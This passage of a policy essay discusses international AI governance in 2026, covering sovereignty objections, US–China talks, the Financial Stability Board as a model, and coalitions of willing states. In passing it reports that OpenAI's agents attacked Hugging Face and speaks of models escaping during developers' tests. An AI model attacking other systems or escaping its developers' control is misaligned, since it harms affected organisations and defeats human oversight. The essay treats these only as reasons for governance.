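Opponents worry most about innovation. The Carolina Principles ask governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which is fair, since people can die when a medical tool is delayed. At Chapel Hill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. That advice suits products whose faults regulators can see and correct, but not a failure that nobody can reverse. By September the harm was also no longer entirely hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

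Sovereignty is a more serious objection to a body that could keep up with AI. If a technical office can revise a threshold by majority vote, a state may be bound by a rule that its parliament never saw and its experts opposed. The United States made a similar complaint about the WTO's Appellate Body before disabling it. Governments could limit the problem by fixing in the treaty which numbers the office may change and by how much, though tight limits would bring back the delays the office was meant to avoid.

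American officials also distrust the UN and similar organisations. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". This distrust goes beyond AI. According to HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*, the United States did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to the G20 summit in Miami, though it is the largest shareholder in both.

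Others think existing regulators are enough. A medicines agency does know far more about judging a diagnostic tool than a new AI office would, but no medicines agency, bank supervisor or aviation authority is responsible for a general-purpose model that escapes during its developer's tests. Even Henna Virkkunen, who considers the EU's AI Act sufficient for rogue AI, told Bloomberg at Chapel Hill that governments should also prepare together for such risks.

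Some governments fear instead that a safety body would help the leading countries keep the best AI for themselves. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology. The account criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, according to Business Standard.

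Canada, an American ally, also warns in its AI strategy that countries risk becoming "subordinate or reliant" on dominant powers and giant cloud companies, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). The strategy suggests that like-minded democracies pool research, talent, compute and purchasing power to create an alternative. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* expects India to side with Washington on growth and technology while pressing firmly for the needs of developing countries.

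These governments will probably judge a new body by whether it helps them get AI. The Finnish and Norwegian call addresses this concern by asking for stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But it offers help with evaluation, not a supply of models or chips, so it would do little to protect a country that fears another sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026.

### The United States and China

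Official American policy promotes AI exports and voluntary cooperation but rejects international authority over American developers. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Kratsios credits flexible, innovation-friendly policies with driving growth. The administration objects to other countries having power over American companies, but it has been willing to use its own power over them. It told OpenAI to delay a public release and forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

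China's official position appears much more favourable to a new institution. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports UN discussions on establishing an international body to govern AI, and calls for testing based on levels of risk. It also states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. China has since founded its own organisation, WAICO, outside the UN.

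China gives up very little by supporting discussions while the United States blocks the result. The Initiative does not give foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers or data centres, and Beijing could cite its emphasis on sovereignty to refuse them. China's answer to a specific offer, such as inspecting one large data centre in each country, would be the best evidence of its intentions.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on non-binding texts. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and each country supported the other's. In September 2026 China endorsed the Carolina Principles, although US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated on the same day that he saw no reason to ease export restrictions on chips.

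President Xi visited Washington later that month. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange planned by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

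An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but no government is obliged to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments are most likely to refuse contact during a crisis, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

American and Chinese officials held earlier talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official talks did not become a regular series before Biden left office. The new dialogue could do more if it took on a task with a deadline, such as agreeing which incidents each side will report and how soon.

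### The Financial Stability Board

Canada's model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a small body that can do a lot without treaty powers. G20 leaders created it in London in April 2009, after the financial crisis, to replace a weaker forum. Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved as host that year, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

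Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with the IMF, the World Bank and several bodies that write financial standards. The United States and China both belong. It decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. A few dozen staff work at its secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinates the bodies that write standards to deal with them. National authorities then put the standards into their own law. Members agree to peer review, and the FSB publishes tables showing which members have adopted which standards.

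Since 2011 the FSB has also published a list of banks, usually about 30, whose failure could damage the global financial system. The FSB can't require these banks to hold extra capital, but their own regulators do. This capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The extra requirement starts at 1% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a requirement of 1.5% needs another $15 billion.

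A technology stability board could similarly list the models that need the strictest tests and leave national regulators to require those tests. It could start work quickly, and neither the United States nor China would have to ratify anything.

The comparison has an important weakness, though, because the FSB's members already had supervisors with legal power over banks when it began. Many governments, including those of Britain and the United States, have no equivalent for AI. A recommendation to test every model above a threshold would achieve little in a country where no official could enforce it. Countries would have to create those powers before the international body is set up or at the same time.

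Solomon also wants his board to evaluate models, whereas the FSB leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. The board would need the developers' permission, a right of access under national law, or results from national institutes. Using the institutes' results is the most realistic option at first, and the existing network of AI institutes could do much of the work.

Even in finance, governments sometimes set the agreed plan aside. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list and had prepared a plan for an orderly failure. When it neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. The United States and Britain have also repeatedly postponed the final part of the international rules on bank capital. The FSB could publicise the delay but not punish either country.

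### One body or several

Canada's board could be the start of a single organisation for AI or one of many offices. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the two arrangements using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements.

A central body avoids duplicated work, and it can have more political weight and keep its own rules consistent. A small country with only two diplomats to send can't follow eight organisations, so having many bodies tends to favour rich states. Kenya, for instance, is the only African member of the testing network.

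One drawback of a large organisation is that it takes years to create. If its founders misjudge the technology, members may also be stuck with the wrong design. Cihon and colleagues also warn that demanding rules can keep states out. They give the example of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its negotiators avoided binding emission targets partly so that the United States, which has since left the agreement twice, could join without a Senate vote.

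When several bodies compete, governments can take an issue to whichever suits them. In the 1980s developing countries resisted stricter patent rules at the UN's intellectual property organisation. Rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they had more to bargain with, and got binding rules through the WTO. An AI developer's government could likewise prefer the body with the easiest tests. But the same freedom can help when one forum is deadlocked. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, agreed on new export controls without Russia.

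Cihon and colleagues find that neither a central body nor several separate ones is always better. They expect fragmentation to continue for now and recommend watching whether the separate bodies cooperate or conflict. They also warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having several.

For AI, the case for separating two functions is clearest when they may need different members, like scientific assessment and inspection, or when combining them creates a conflict of interest, like promoting AI and inspecting it. Incident reporting and testing belong closer together, because each new kind of escape should lead to a new test. If different organisations handle them, those organisations need at least a shared definition of an incident and a duty to pass on what they learn.

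A single treaty covering several specialised bodies would let states exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. It would take a long time to negotiate, however, so the bodies that need no treaty should not be delayed until it is agreed.

### Who would join first

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14–15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a Florida resort owned by President Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI and other new technology one of three main topics. The leaders will consider whether to formally adopt the Carolina Principles.

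Burnham probably won't push his compact there. According to the Politico report relayed by enikos.gr, he is expected to begin with private talks and aim for a broad agreement a year later. Few people know what form it would take. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board.

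Willing countries have some power over developers if they act together. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose essay PYMNTS summarises, suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Suppose the tests cost a developer $100 million a year, and it earns $30 million a year in profit from each country before paying for them. If one country demanded the tests, the developer would do better to leave that market. If four demanded the same tests and accepted the same results, leaving would lose it $120 million a year, so it would do the tests.

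Getting to four is difficult when each country would prefer the others to go first. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian call. The United States could also argue that such a condition breaks the spirit of the G20 ministers' promise in September to address "unnecessary market access barriers" and avoid regulations that needlessly obstruct trade. The word "unnecessary" means the promise still allows a real safety test, but American officials would probably dispute how necessary the test was.

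Another group of willing states could include the United States. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), but nothing binding came of it. This alliance would cover most of the leading developers from the start. But China would see it as one of the exclusive groups that its Initiative opposes, and American developers would have little reason to slow down while their Chinese rivals stayed outside.

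Starting with willing states has worked before. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer began in 1987 with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every UN member now belongs. But the United States was a founder, and DuPont, the American company that was the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, was already working on alternatives.

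The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is a more worrying precedent. Willing states completed the negotiations without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, but those three did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because the treaty did not restrain Russia. A group of countries that limited its own AI developers could face the same pressure.

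Waiting for the great powers also has drawbacks, and some useful work doesn't need their agreement. In 2027, Canada, Britain, the EU and others could adopt a common form for reporting incidents, recognise each other's test results and train testers from poorer countries. They could also invite the United States and China to observe.

For limits on large training runs, though, the US–China dialogue is the better starting point, because almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China, the two countries that would be missing. The two governments could first tell each other about serious incidents, then exchange notice of their largest training runs, and later allow visits to a few data centres. Other countries that make chips or host data centres would need to join before the two accepted firm limits, because developers could otherwise move abroad.

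The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed roughly this course. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and other countries negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.
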